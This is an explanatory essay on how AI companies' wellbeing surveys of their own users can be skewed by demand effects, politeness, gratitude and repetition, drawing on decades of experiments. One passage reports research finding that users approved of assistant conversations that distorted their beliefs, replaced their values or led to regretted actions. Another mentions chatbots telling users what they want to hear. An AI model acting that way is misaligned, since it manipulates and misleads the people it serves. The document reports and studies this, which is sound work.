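# When an AI Product Asks Its Own Users to Rate Their Wellbeing: Reactivity and Demand Effects

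## What a wellbeing rating measures and how asking can alter it

Companies that make AI chatbots have begun to survey their users about their lives as well as about the product. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), for example, is an Anthropic study of about 2,000 people who use its assistant, Claude. Such surveys rely on self-reports, which can change for reasons that have little to do with the respondent's life. Suppose a user has spent twenty minutes with a chatbot on a difficult letter to her landlord. She thanks it, and a question appears under its last reply: "Overall, how is your life going these days?" She taps 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. That may be an accurate rating, but she may also have felt warmly towards an assistant that had just helped her, supposed that the company would like a high number, been unwilling to tell a software company about her divorce, or repeated her answer from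 the month before.

A wellbeing rating is a person's own numerical answer about how they feel now or how their life is going. A company that averages thousands of these ratings needs to know how much of the average reflects its users' lives and how much is an effect of being asked.

### Four questions that could stand in the same spot

"How do you feel right now?" is a question about momentary mood, and "How satisfied are you with your life these days?" is about life satisfaction. Both concern subjective wellbeing, which the OECD's (2025) guidelines for national statistics offices divide into affect (a person's feelings, usually at a particular time), life evaluation (a reflective judgment on one's life or some part of it) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile). Life satisfaction has become the standard measure, and by 2023 close to 90% of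 OECD countries collected it in nationally representative household surveys.

Mood and life satisfaction need to be measured differently. The OECD regards questions about feelings as most accurate when they cover a short recall period, such as a day. To get a fair picture of someone's moods, researchers often use experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, in which they ask people repeatedly during daily life how they feel at that moment, usually by phone. A prompt that appears only when a chat ends samples an unrepresentative set of moments, those just after the product has helped or failed.

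"How satisfied are you with this assistant?" asks for an opinion of the product. "Has this assistant improved your wellbeing?" asks for a credited benefit, a person's statement that the product did them good. Neither answer is a wellbeing rating. The OECD's definition of subjective wellbeing excludes some perceptions that surveys can collect, such as trust in government. A user's opinion of a chatbot also falls outside the definition, since even a miserable person can be delighted with a chatbot.

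Ratings of product satisfaction and credited benefit are also more sensitive than ratings of life satisfaction to who the respondent believes is asking, whether that is the assistant, its company or an outside body. When an assistant asks users to rate it, a low score criticises the assistant directly, whereas a low score for life satisfaction doesn't criticise anyone in the conversation.

Credited benefit is also hard to judge accurately. The user with the landlord letter would have to compare her present life with the one she would have had without the assistant. She can only guess at that other life, and gratitude can easily sway her guess. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) warns that clinical trial participants who know which treatment they are getting may exaggerate its benefits if they believe it should be more widely available.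 The same could happen with chatbot users, who always know what they are using and, if they are keen on it, may well want others to have it.

Who asks can still affect ratings of mood and life satisfaction. French and colleagues also pointed out that patients whom a clinician assesses regularly may try to appear needier in order to get services, or more competent in order to keep the relationship productive. A user who expects the assistant to be gentler after a low score has a similar reason to rate their wellbeing lower than it is.

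### Approval of a conversation

Anthropic's own data give a good reason to distinguish approval from wellbeing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. A classifier built on a Claude model graded each conversation from none to severe. The study then sampled more than 500,000 Claude.ai interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

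Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. This held for beliefs, values and actions, and across subject areas. But the share fell well below the baseline when the transcript contained signs that a user had actually acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs. These transcripts often included regret, for instance over a message that the assistant had drafted and the user had sent to a partner or relative. Approval stayed above the baseline, however, when a user appeared to have actually taken on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that people's picture of reality can become distorted without their noticing.

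Nobody asked these users how their lives were going, so the finding cannot show that the conversations they liked made them unhappy. It also compares different conversations and doesn't follow any one user from approval to regret. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers the whole conversation and doesn't record what the same person would have thought of a more cautious reply. People who press the button may also be unusual. In its summary of the work, Anthropic expects the sample to contain too many notably helpful and notably bad conversations. Still, the result is enough to rule out approval as a stand-in for wellbeing. Users gave above-average ratings to a kind of conversation that some of them came to regret, and those who ended up believing something false kept giving high ratings.

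### What the asking can do

Researchers have several overlapping terms for the ways asking a question can change the answer. A *demand effect* is a change in answers caused by the respondent's guess about what the asker hopes to find. The idea goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne's work on demand characteristics, the cues from which participants infer what an experimenter expects. In the landlord case, the user supposes that a chatbot company would like to hear that its customers are thriving, so she gives a higher rating than she otherwise would.

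*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good or avoid disapproval. It can occur even when the respondent has no idea what the asker hopes to hear. The same user might hide her loneliness from any stranger, including a census worker. Social desirability can even counteract a demand effect. If she guesses that the company wants to show how lonely people are before they find its product, that guess would lower her rating, while her pride would raise it.

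A *politeness effect* occurs when people rate something more kindly to its face than they would to a third party. Because the effect depends on who receives the rating, it mostly influences how satisfied users say they are with the product and how much they say it has helped them. A user could give a kinder score directly to the assistant that helped her even if she didn't know what the company hoped for.

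Demand effects, social desirability and politeness all produce what survey researchers would call a reporting shift, in which the answer changes but wellbeing does not. *Measurement reactivity* is broader and covers any change that measuring something causes, either in the thing itself or in reports of it. French and colleagues include changes in people's behaviour and emotions as well as in the data they provide about themselves. For example, people who can read their step count on a pedometer tend to walk more. A weekly question about life satisfaction might lead a user to brood or to ring a friend, and either would change her wellbeing along with her answer.

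The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour or state that occurs because people know they are being studied. It is named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where output rose among workers whom managers supervised intensively as part of a research programme, in studies from 1924 to 1933. A user who learns that researchers analyse her chats may change what she types even if nobody asks her a question. Conversely, someone who keeps a private mood diary may react to the measuring even though no researcher is studying them.

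Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, noted that other authors defined the effect unclearly, if at all, and *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* calls for new concepts to replace it. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *Research participation effects*, proposed grouping the well-known biases of surveys and cohort studies under one heading because they thought the biases were connected. For anyone reading a company's scores, the label matters less than whether people's wellbeing changed or only their answers did.

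### An accounting of the score

That distinction can go into a simple sum:

**reported score = wellbeing + asker shift + repetition shift + noise**

The asker shift is the part of the answer that depends on who the respondent believes is asking. Demand effects and politeness contribute to it, as does social desirability to the extent that people care more about one asker's opinion than another's. The repetition shift is a drift in how people answer a question after they have answered it before, again with no change in their wellbeing. Noise is haphazard error, such as misreading the scale or tapping the wrong answer.

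Noise averages out over many people because it raises some scores and lowers others. The shifts do not average out if they push most people the same way. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 2,000 users has a standard error of about 0.045 points, but an average asker shift of 0.3 points stays at 0.3 however many users respond.

A survey yields only the total, so nobody can observe the terms of the sum separately. But if researchers randomly assign users to two different askers and hold everything else equal, the difference between the average ratings estimates the difference between the two asker shifts.

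Now let the same people answer twice, and assume that nothing else in their lives has changed in the meantime. With noise averaged out:

**change in reported score = product's effect + mood effect of asking + change in asker shift + change in repetition shift**

The mood effect of asking is a real change in wellbeing caused by the question itself. It counts as part of the product's effect on users if the assistant will keep checking in with them permanently, but it is an artefact of the study if the questions stop when the survey ends.

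A company can see its users' wellbeing ratings improve even though its product did nothing to improve their wellbeing. Suppose it asks a group of new users about their life satisfaction in January and again in July. In January they hardly know the assistant. By July they have grown fond of it and become used to the question, but being asked has not affected their mood.

| Invented averages, 0–10 scale | January | July |
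|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Asker shift | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Repetition shift | 0 | +0.1 |
| Reported score | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The reported score rose by 0.4 points, 0.3 from growing fondness and 0.1 from repetition. If the asker shift had been 0.4 in both months, the January average would have been 6.9, and the false gain would have been only the 0.1 from repetition. A constant shift inflates both months' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the change between them.

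The same holds when a company compares heavy users with light ones. If everyone adds the same amount *a* to their score, the gap between the groups doesn't change. But if each person adds *a* + *b* × weekly hours, the reported gap is the true gap plus *b* times the difference in hours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.05 points per hour, and that heavy users spend ten hours a week and light users two. The heavy users then gain a spurious 0.4 points relative to the light users. If each weekly hour actually lowered wellbeing by 0.03 points, heavy users would be 0.24 points worse off than light users, but the survey would show them 0.16 points better off. If *b* were 0.03, the survey would show no relationship between use and wellbeing. A shift that grows with attachment to the assistant would distort a comparison of more and less attached users in the same way.

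A control group helps with some of this. French and colleagues stress that measurement reactivity does not by itself bias a trial, but it can when, for example, researchers measure the groups differently. They therefore recommend identical measurement in every group. If people without the product answer the same questions on the same schedule, the effects of repetition and of asking on mood cancel out, provided that both groups react alike. The asker shift may not cancel, because only people with the product could have grown fond of it. And if the product works through regular check-ins, surveying the control group regularly gives it some of the same benefit, so the comparison will understate the product's effect.

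Even a constant shift in ratings caused by who is asking is a problem when a company compares its users' average with a national survey. The company asked one group and a statistics office asked the other, so the gap between the averages includes any difference in how much each asker shifted the ratings.

Sharma and colleagues met a version of the problem in their feedback data, where signs of user vulnerability rose substantially over the year. Users' lives might have become harder, though the researchers thought this unlikely. Users might have become more comfortable disclosing their troubles, which would be a reporting shift. Or a different mix of people might have been pressing the feedback buttons. The researchers could not distinguish these explanations with their data. The accounting doesn't cover a changing mix, because it describes the same people over time. When some people drop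 out and others join, the average can change even if no individual's score does.

### From the chat window to an outside survey

A company can influence the asker shift through the way it arranges the survey. At one extreme, the assistant itself asks in the chat. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a similar arrangement. Over one week, tens of thousands of Claude users in 159 countries talked with the company's AI interviewer about their hopes and fears about AI, though the interviewer did not collect wellbeing ratings. When the channel, meaning the place where the question appears, is a chat with an AI, a user who judges the product may feel that she is judging the party she is talking to.

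The company can instead ask in its own name, through an app pop-up or an email. The user should then feel less need to be polite to the assistant, but she still knows whose product she is discussing and who will read her answer.

A company can also share the work with outsiders. For its Public Record survey of late 2025, on attitudes to AI, Anthropic questioned 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov. The sample included people who do not use AI, so politeness towards an assistant they used could not affect their answers, but it was still Anthropic's survey. In a 2026 pilot, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, configured analyses of user conversations. Anthropic, which controlled access to the data, had its legal and privacy teams review the configurations and then ran each analysis on about 250,000 conversations. Nobody puts a question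 to users in this kind of work, so it involves no asker shift, but it also yields no wellbeing ratings.

Under fully independent administration, the people who ask the questions, hold the data and analyze the results are all outside the company whose product the survey concerns. Respondents have less reason to be polite to an outside asker. They may tell an outside data holder things they would not tell the company, and an outside analyst has no product to protect when choosing which results to publish. But the asker shift depends on who respondents believe is asking. A university survey that arrives under the company's logo may draw the same flattering answers as the company's own, and an unbranded company survey may draw frank ones. Full independence also does not reduce the repetition shift or the mood effect of asking, and people will still withhold whatever they would hide from any stranger.

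## Politeness and gratitude toward an assistant that asks

Politeness may account for part of the asker shift. In *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book about how people treat computers and television, Reeves and Nass use the example of Ed Koch, a New York mayor who used to ask people, "How am I doing?" Most people would tell a smiling mayor that he was doing well, but some of them would say he was doing badly if a newspaper's pollster asked the same question. Koch would therefore hear kinder and more uniform answers than the pollster. Reeves and Nass wondered whether people would be similarly polite to a computer that asked about itself.

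### How politeness could change a rating

The assistant that helped the user with her landlord letter wrote in full sentences, took turns with her, and did a job that a friend or a clerk might have done. Reeves and Nass argue that cues like these are enough to set off social habits, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved like a person was one. She can know that she is using software and still respond to it socially.

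Then the assistant asks how helpful it was. Suppose she found the letter mediocre and would have told a friend that it deserved a 5. Saying so to the assistant itself, minutes after it helped her, feels rude, so she gives it a 7. Another user, who thought his letter was excellent, would give a 9 no matter who asked, so politeness doesn't change his answer.

Politeness should make ratings more alike as well as higher. Suppose five users would honestly rate their wellbeing 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, but are too polite to give the assistant anything below 7. Their ratings become 7, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The average rises from 6.2 to 7.6, the standard deviation falls from 2.1 to 0.8, and the three least satisfied users all give the same rating. Real politeness affects people less uniformly than this. But if it raises low ratings more than high ones, it hides a product's failures and makes groups of users with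 good and bad experiences look more similar than they are.

### The experiments of the 1990s

Reeves and Nass first had 22 people in a laboratory each learn twenty facts about American life from a computer and take a test on it. The computer then displayed a message saying that it had done a great job. Half of the participants rated its performance on that same computer, and the other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room. The screens showed only text and buttons. People who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", and their ratings varied less.

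Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, reported two studies of 30 people each, the first using computers that communicated by text and the second using computers with voices. Participants did a task with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on another, identical computer, or on paper. In both studies, people who answered on the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings than either of the other groups.

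The differences were very large. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction Overestimated?*, put them at 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the computer's rating would be roughly two to four points higher when it asked the question itself.

Participants didn't think they had been polite. When Reeves and Nass told them about the prediction afterwards, all of them said they would never change an evaluation to please a computer. The researchers had also picked experienced users, many of whom wrote programs, to make sure nobody thought the machine had feelings. Nobody reported having thought of the programmer, so consideration for that person probably doesn't explain the ratings. Participants who used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so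 such consideration should have made them equally kind on each. This explanation is more plausible for a commercial chatbot, because its users know the company's name and may well suppose that someone there reads the scores.

A bigger problem is that each group in the 1999 studies had only ten people. With groups that small, two averages must differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to pass an ordinary significance test. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in eight, and would then overstate it at least twofold. The 1999 results are therefore much better evidence that politeness to computers can occur than that it shifts ratings by two points on a ten-point scale.

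### Later tests with other devices

Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, got the opposite result. They gave 25 people who had never used a handheld computer seven tasks on one of four handhelds or an early smartphone. Users mentioned fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present than when it was absent. How well people had performed on a palm computer explained their opinions far better than whether the computer was there. Seeing the awkward device may have reminded them of what had gone wrong.

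Leichtmann and Nitsch reviewed several other attempts before running their own. In one, 63 people met a life-sized virtual man called MAX and then rated him on four scales. MAX asked some of them for their ratings, while others filled in a questionnaire in the same room or outside it. He was rated more competent when he asked than on the questionnaire in the same room, but no other difference was significant. In another, with 72 people, Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula varied the website as well as the computer. Which computer people used made no significant difference to their ratings. The website changed ratings by 0.49 standard deviations, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.96. Perhaps people had begun to be polite to the software rather than the computer. That would be natural with a chatbot, which looks the same on a phone and a laptop.

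Researchers at the University of Würzburg repeated the 1999 design with smartphones and 108 volunteers. Each person learned twenty facts about Canada on a phone and then took a test on it. The phone showed everyone the same score, 8 out of 12, and a message saying it had prepared them well. Participants then rated the phone's teaching, using either the same phone, another of the same model or their own. Ratings on the first two hardly differed, but people who used their own phones gave lower and more varied ratings.

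The volunteers who felt closest to their own phones produced most of that gap. On average they gave the teaching phone 5.6 out of 10, compared with 7.4 from those who felt less close to their phones and 7.9 from people who answered on the teaching phone itself. The closest group may have felt free to be honest on their own phones, or they may have marked down the teaching phone out of loyalty to their own. The group had only 17 people, and the researchers could not tell these explanations apart. Either way, the result suggests that a person's relationship with the device asking the questions can matter more than whether that device is also the one being rated.

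Leichtmann and Nitsch expected robots to elicit more politeness than a desktop computer because robots have bodies and can gesture. In their study, 107 students at a German military university each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours and said it planned to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated how likable Pepper was and how well the conversation had gone. Some gave their ratings to Pepper itself, and the others gave them to a smaller humanoid robot or a tablet computer. None of the differences between the groups was significant, and the tablet group gave the highest average ratings on both measures.

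The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that people were kinder when the device asked about itself.

| Test | People | The device itself compared with | Difference (95% interval, where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, Nass and colleagues | 30 and 30 | Another computer, or paper | 1.07 to 2.06 across comparisons |
| Virtual man, competence | 63 | Questionnaire in the same room | 0.66 |
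| Smartphones | 108 | Another phone of the same model | about 0.15 (−0.31 to 0.62) |
| Smartphones | 108 | The participant's own phone | 0.57 (0.10 to 1.04) |
| Robot, likability, Leichtmann and Nitsch | 107 | Another robot | 0.41 (−0.07 to 0.88) |
| Robot, likability | 107 | Tablet | −0.06 (−0.54 to 0.41) |
| Robot, quality of conversation | 107 | Another robot | 0.07 (−0.40 to 0.54) |
| Robot, quality of conversation | 107 | Tablet | −0.38 (−0.86 to 0.10) |

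### Why the results disagree

The smartphone and robot experiments had only about 36 people per group, so a difference had to reach nearly 0.5 standard deviations to be significant. The difference of 0.41 in the robot's likability fell short of that, but if it is real, it would be a substantial bias in a company's survey. Leichtmann and Nitsch had planned for a medium to large effect, and they later calculated that they would have needed 222 people to detect one of the size typical in social psychology. The two experiments are therefore weak evidence that politeness is absent. They are much stronger evidence against differences as large as those from 1999, because every interval in the table ends below 1.07, the smallest of those differences.

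Politeness does not clearly increase with familiarity with the type of device. Experienced computer users in the 1990s were polite, while newcomers to handhelds were not. But the smartphone volunteers, who had used such phones for years, were no kinder about the phone that had taught them when they answered on it than when they answered on another of the same model. Closeness to one particular device seems a more promising explanation than general experience, though it rests on a single small experiment.

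The design of the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. Pepper chatted with the students but did nothing for them, so they had little reason to feel grateful. They also rated the conversation above 4 on a five-point scale, so they had few harsh opinions to soften out of politeness. And the tablet read its questions aloud in a computer voice, as the robots did, so it may have seemed sociable too. These explanations don't apply to the smartphone study, in which the phone taught people something and praised itself, much as the original computers had.

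Making the machine seem more human doesn't reliably increase the effect either. In three studies that Leichtmann and Nitsch also reviewed, each with more than 1,000 participants, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added cues such as pictures and voices to automated surveys. They measured how much people tried to make a good impression and found only one significant effect, which was very small. Participants didn't rate the machine, so the studies are only indirect evidence about politeness. But they were large enough to detect a modest effect, and they give little reason to expect that a voice or face alone would make people much kinder.

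Together, the experiments suggest that an assistant that asks about itself may score between 0 and about 0.4 standard deviations higher. On a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is at most about 0.8 points. The effect could be larger for an assistant that someone has used every day for a year, which none of these experiments came close to testing.

### Chatbots built on language models

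No published experiment appears to have tested this with a modern chatbot by varying who asks for the rating. Researchers still rely on the older work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, starts its discussion of politeness with the claim that people apply social rules to computers, citing a 1994 paper by Nass and colleagues.

Recent experiments have instead varied how polite the chatbot is. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback, and some participants found the polite style too soft or complained that the chatbot told them what it thought they wanted to hear. Ludlage (2026) randomly assigned 104 people to a polite or rude conversation with a partner presented as a human or a chatbot, and measured how the conversation made them feel. Neither design can show whether people judge a chatbot more kindly when they are answering the chatbot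 itself.

AI interviewers have collected ratings of themselves. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were talking to a machine rated it as polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and somewhat less highly for compassion. The researchers had decided in advance to count the interviewer as a success if its average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. Respondents could easily lift the ratings above that threshold by being courteous.

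People may be more or less polite to a chatbot today than they were to computers in the 1990s. A chatbot that can discuss a user's divorce offers far more social cues than a black-and-white screen of facts about teenagers. But *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that people are more direct with AI than with each other, and that their politeness declines faster over the course of an interaction with AI than with a human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people tried harder to appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Still, someone who gives a chatbot blunt instructions might be reluctant to rate it poorly, so a decline in polite phrasing is weak evidence that users have stopped sparing the assistant's feelings.

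### Gratitude

Gratitude, unlike politeness, requires that someone has helped. A person can be polite even to a waiter who has brought the wrong dish. Gratitude should also grow with the value of the help, and it doesn't depend on the helper being the one who asks. A grateful patient will praise her surgeon to her neighbours, and probably to an independent interviewer too.

All three groups in the 1999 politeness experiments did a task with a computer before rating it, and they differed in how they gave their ratings. If participants were grateful enough to praise the computer to anybody, their gratitude would have raised scores in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. An experiment that changes only the asker can therefore find no politeness effect even when gratitude inflates every group's ratings.

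In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. In what looked like a web search, a computer gave half of the participants very useful information and the other half mediocre information. Each person was then asked to compare colours on a screen, supposedly to help a computer build a palette that matched human vision, and could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run their search and half on an identical one.

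Among people who had received useful information, those who stayed with the same computer completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved to another computer completed 5.9. Those who stayed also worked longer, about 104 seconds compared with 60, and got more of the comparisons right. A dislike of changing computers can't easily explain this, because people who had received mediocre information made more mistakes when they stayed with the same computer than when they moved to another. Fogg and Nass called the first pattern reciprocity and the second retaliation.

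The experiment measured effort, so its result is harder to dismiss than a few generous questionnaire ratings. But it had only about 19 people in each group, and doing favours for a computer is not the same as overrating it. A grateful user might instead answer a survey carefully and honestly. Gratitude could also affect who answers at all, since people may be more willing to take the assistant's survey when it has just helped them than when it has let them down.

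It is unclear how far such gratitude spreads beyond the helper. Fogg and Nass's participants did not extend it to a second, identical computer. In a similar experiment in Japan, however, people also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand as the first. If chatbot users behave like the Japanese participants, some of their gratitude toward the assistant would carry over to an email from the company.

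### What therapy clients do

Psychotherapy is a closer parallel to a chatbot that supports people than a computer lesson is. The client has often told the therapist painful things, depends on the therapist's goodwill, and may have to give a frank opinion to someone she will see again next week. Many therapists ask clients to rate the working alliance, meaning their bond and their agreement on the therapy's goals and methods. If politeness inflates ratings in any setting, one would expect it to inflate these.

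*The influence of demand characteristics and social desirability on clients' ratings* (Reese et al., 2013) tested this with 102 clients at two sites, who completed a short rating form after each of their first three sessions. The researchers randomly assigned clients to three groups. One group filled in the form with the therapist present and discussed it straight away, another filled it in alone and discussed it at the next session, and the third filled it in alone and their therapists never saw the scores. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. They correlated with an established measure of the therapeutic alliance, but not with a measure of clients' general tendency to give socially desirable answers.

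Reese and colleagues concluded that neither the therapist's presence nor the knowledge that the therapist would see the score had inflated the ratings. It is reasonable to conclude that there was no large effect, but an experiment with about 34 clients per group and one rating from each would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about three times in four. The study's repeated ratings made a miss somewhat less likely, but it could still have missed a bias of the size that seems plausible for computers.

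The result may also have a substantive explanation. A therapy client has a reason to be honest, because saying that a session went badly may lead to a better one next week, and a therapist who sits down to discuss the score is plainly inviting criticism. The computers of the 1990s discouraged criticism by announcing that they had done a great job before asking for an opinion. An assistant that asks "I hope that helped! How did I do?" similarly encourages praise, while one that asks "What should I have done differently?" invites criticism. Neither the therapy trial nor the computer experiments compared wordings like these, so this explanation for their different results is still a guess.

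### From rating the helper to rating one's own life

Except for one result about mood, all of this evidence concerns how people rate the helper. People who flatter the mayor about his record have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own happiness to him. Politeness would raise users' ratings of their own lives only if they felt that a low rating would reflect badly on the assistant.

When an assistant asks users how much it has helped them, they are judging the one asking, which invites politeness. Gratitude should also affect their answers, and it may remain even if someone else asks. Health care researchers face both problems when they interview patients as they leave the clinic instead of at home.

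Politeness and gratitude are most likely to distort users' ratings of their lives when the assistant has been helping them with personal problems. Suppose a user has talked to a chatbot about her divorce every night for two months, and it asks how things are going overall. A low rating would suggest that the conversations have not helped much. She may not consciously think this, but she is in the same position as a pupil whose tutor asks how the exam went. If she had used the chatbot only to fix spreadsheets, the same rating would not reflect on the chatbot's help.

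An assistant that appears to care can also raise a user's wellbeing rating, even if it has never tried to improve anything. It may remember that a user's mother is ill and write that it hopes the user has been sleeping better. People often tell a worried relative that they are fine, and some users may do the same for software that seems worried about them. But apparent concern can also lower the rating, because people admit some things more readily to a machine than to a person, and they can tell a sympathetic listener about a bad month. Attachment to the assistant therefore probably makes the shift in the rating larger, but the shift could be up or down.

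The order of the questions could create a link between users' ratings of the assistant and of their lives where none existed. A user who has just said that the assistant improved her life "a great deal" might feel inconsistent if she then rated her life a 4. Asking about her life before mentioning the product avoids this problem.

In the reciprocity experiment, people who stayed with a computer that had given them good help reported more positive feelings than people who moved to another computer after equally good help. After poor help, those who stayed reported less positive feelings than those who moved. This is the only result here in which the quality of a computer's earlier help affected what people said about themselves. Those who stayed after good help may really have felt happier, since doing a favour for a helpful partner can be pleasant, or they may only have reported it. Fogg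 and Nass gave no average mood scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. A good mood after a helpful chat might also affect how people judge their lives as a whole, but the experiment measured only their feelings at that moment.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference between kinds of user could matter. Suppose that politeness raises ratings of the assistant by 0.3 standard deviations, that life ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that politeness works on life ratings in the same way, but only for users who take the question as a question about the assistant. If *p* is the share of users who take it that way:

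**shift in the average life rating = *p* × 0.3 × 2 points**

If one user in ten takes it that way, the average rises by 0.06 points, which few surveys could detect. If half do, it rises by 0.3 points. A company that compared people who use its chatbot for emotional support (*p* = 0.5) with people who use it for programming (*p* = 0.1) would overstate the first group's wellbeing relative to the second's by 0.24 points. These shares are invented, and the shift could even be negative for some users, as the caring assistant example illustrates.

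Companies could estimate the carry-over directly. After ordinary conversations, they could randomly assign users to answer either in the chat or on a plain form from an outside body, with everyone rating both their life and the assistant. The difference between the groups' ratings of the assistant would show how much the asker affects opinions of the product, and the difference between their life ratings would show how much of that effect carries over. Reliably detecting a politeness effect of 0.3 standard deviations on product ratings would take about 175 users in each group. Detecting a shift of 0.06 points in life ratings would take about 17,500 in each group, which is far more than a psychology laboratory could recruit but easy for a company with millions of users.

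## Guessing what the company hopes to hear

A demand effect occurs only if the user with the landlord letter forms some idea of what the company hopes to find and that idea changes the rating she gives. Politeness, by contrast, can raise a rating even if the user never wonders why the assistant asked.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people treat an experiment partly as a puzzle, trying to work out what the researcher wants to show and then acting in a way that supports it. Orne called this playing the "good subject" and thought that people did it largely without realising. Volunteers often asked afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment. They were also very obliging. When Orne's team asked casual acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they usually asked why, whereas people who had agreed to take part in a short experiment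 asked where they should do them.

Orne attributed much of this to students' respect for science, which a software company can't count on. But a chatbot's users may have their own reasons for wanting its survey to go well. Someone who relies on the assistant at work would not want the company to withdraw it, and someone who talks to it every night may see a high rating as a vote to keep it unchanged. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* quotes Orne's later definition of demand characteristics, which covers what people report about their own experience as well as what they do in a laboratory.

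### How people work out what a survey is for

Orne's list of cues included campus rumours, what volunteers heard when they signed up, the researcher, the laboratory and the procedure. The most obvious equivalent in a company's survey is the sponsor's name, because everyone knows that a business would rather hear good news about its product. The wording can make a user's guess more specific. A user who reads "How much has the assistant improved your life?" can tell that the company has an improvement in mind, while "Has it made your life better, worse or neither?" reveals less about the answer the company hopes for.

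The order and timing of questions also give users cues. Ten questions about how often someone uses a chatbot, followed by one about loneliness, suggest that the company is looking for a link between the two. The order of questions in Anthropic's interviews could give similar hints. A question about life satisfaction straight after a long conversation about a divorce looks like a test of that conversation. As Orne pointed out, when a researcher gives the same test before and after a treatment, even the dullest student realises that the researcher expects a change. If a company asks about loneliness, launches a companion feature and asks again a month later, its users can easily guess which way the scores are supposed to move.

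People can pick up an expectation that nobody has stated. In one of Orne's experiments, people spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red "panic button". The other group, of ten people, had no button, and the researchers told them they were controls in a study of sensory deprivation. Neither group went through any sensory deprivation, but the groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures. The experiment was tiny, and only six of the differences passed even a lenient significance test. In a wellbeing check-in, a helpline number beneath a question about mood is something like the panic button. It is a sensible precaution, but it may also lead users to think the company expects to find distress.

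Before anyone answers its survey, a company can find out what the survey suggests to people. Orne recommended showing the whole procedure to people similar to the participants, without letting them respond, and asking what they thought the researcher was trying to prove. He advised starting with an open question. If someone said "I don't know", he advised encouraging them to guess, because participants like to appear naive and researchers like to believe that they are.

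### From a guess to a different answer

Even a correct guess has no effect unless the user wants to act on it and knows how. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, built a model of this process. In simplified form:

**answer given = honest answer + *r* × *g***

Here *g* is the respondent's guess about what the company wants, from −1 if they are certain it wants a low answer to +1 if they are certain it wants a high one. *r* is how far they would move their answer toward what the company wants if they were certain, and it is negative for people who would rather thwart the company. Respondents answer honestly if they have no idea what the company wants (*g* = 0) or don't care (*r* = 0). If the user with the landlord letter is fairly sure that the company wants a high number (*g* = 0.5), and would add 0.6 points if she were certain (*r* = 0.6),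 her rating goes up by 0.3.

Respondents often fail to notice what a survey is about. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experiments, mostly about political attitudes, with more than 12,000 people. They told some participants the hypothesis beforehand and later asked everyone to pick it from a list of six or seven. About a third of the people given no information chose correctly. In the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis outright raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points, so many people had apparently not taken in a sentence they had read a few minutes earlier.

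Most people who do notice seem willing to help. de Quidt and colleagues had online workers do a task once normally and then again with a message that they would do the researchers a favour by choosing a higher amount, or a lower one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the opposite way. In a separate ten-minute key-pressing task, pleasing the researchers was worth about as much to participants as a 20% rise in pay. In their model, people can care more about pleasing a researcher than a firm, or the reverse, but all the messages in these experiments came from researchers.

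Users who are attached to an assistant may be more willing to give the answers they think the company wants. In *The good-subject effect*, an accomplice of the researchers told 100 people the supposed hypothesis before they did a laboratory task. The participants tended to confirm it, but how strongly they did so depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. If the same is true of chatbots, *r* will be larger among users who are fond of the assistant.

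To test whether participants could produce the result researchers expected, Mummolo and Peterson also offered some of them a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. In two samples from a commercial survey company, it made no detectable difference. Mummolo and Peterson concluded that most respondents could not produce the expected result even when they had a reason to.

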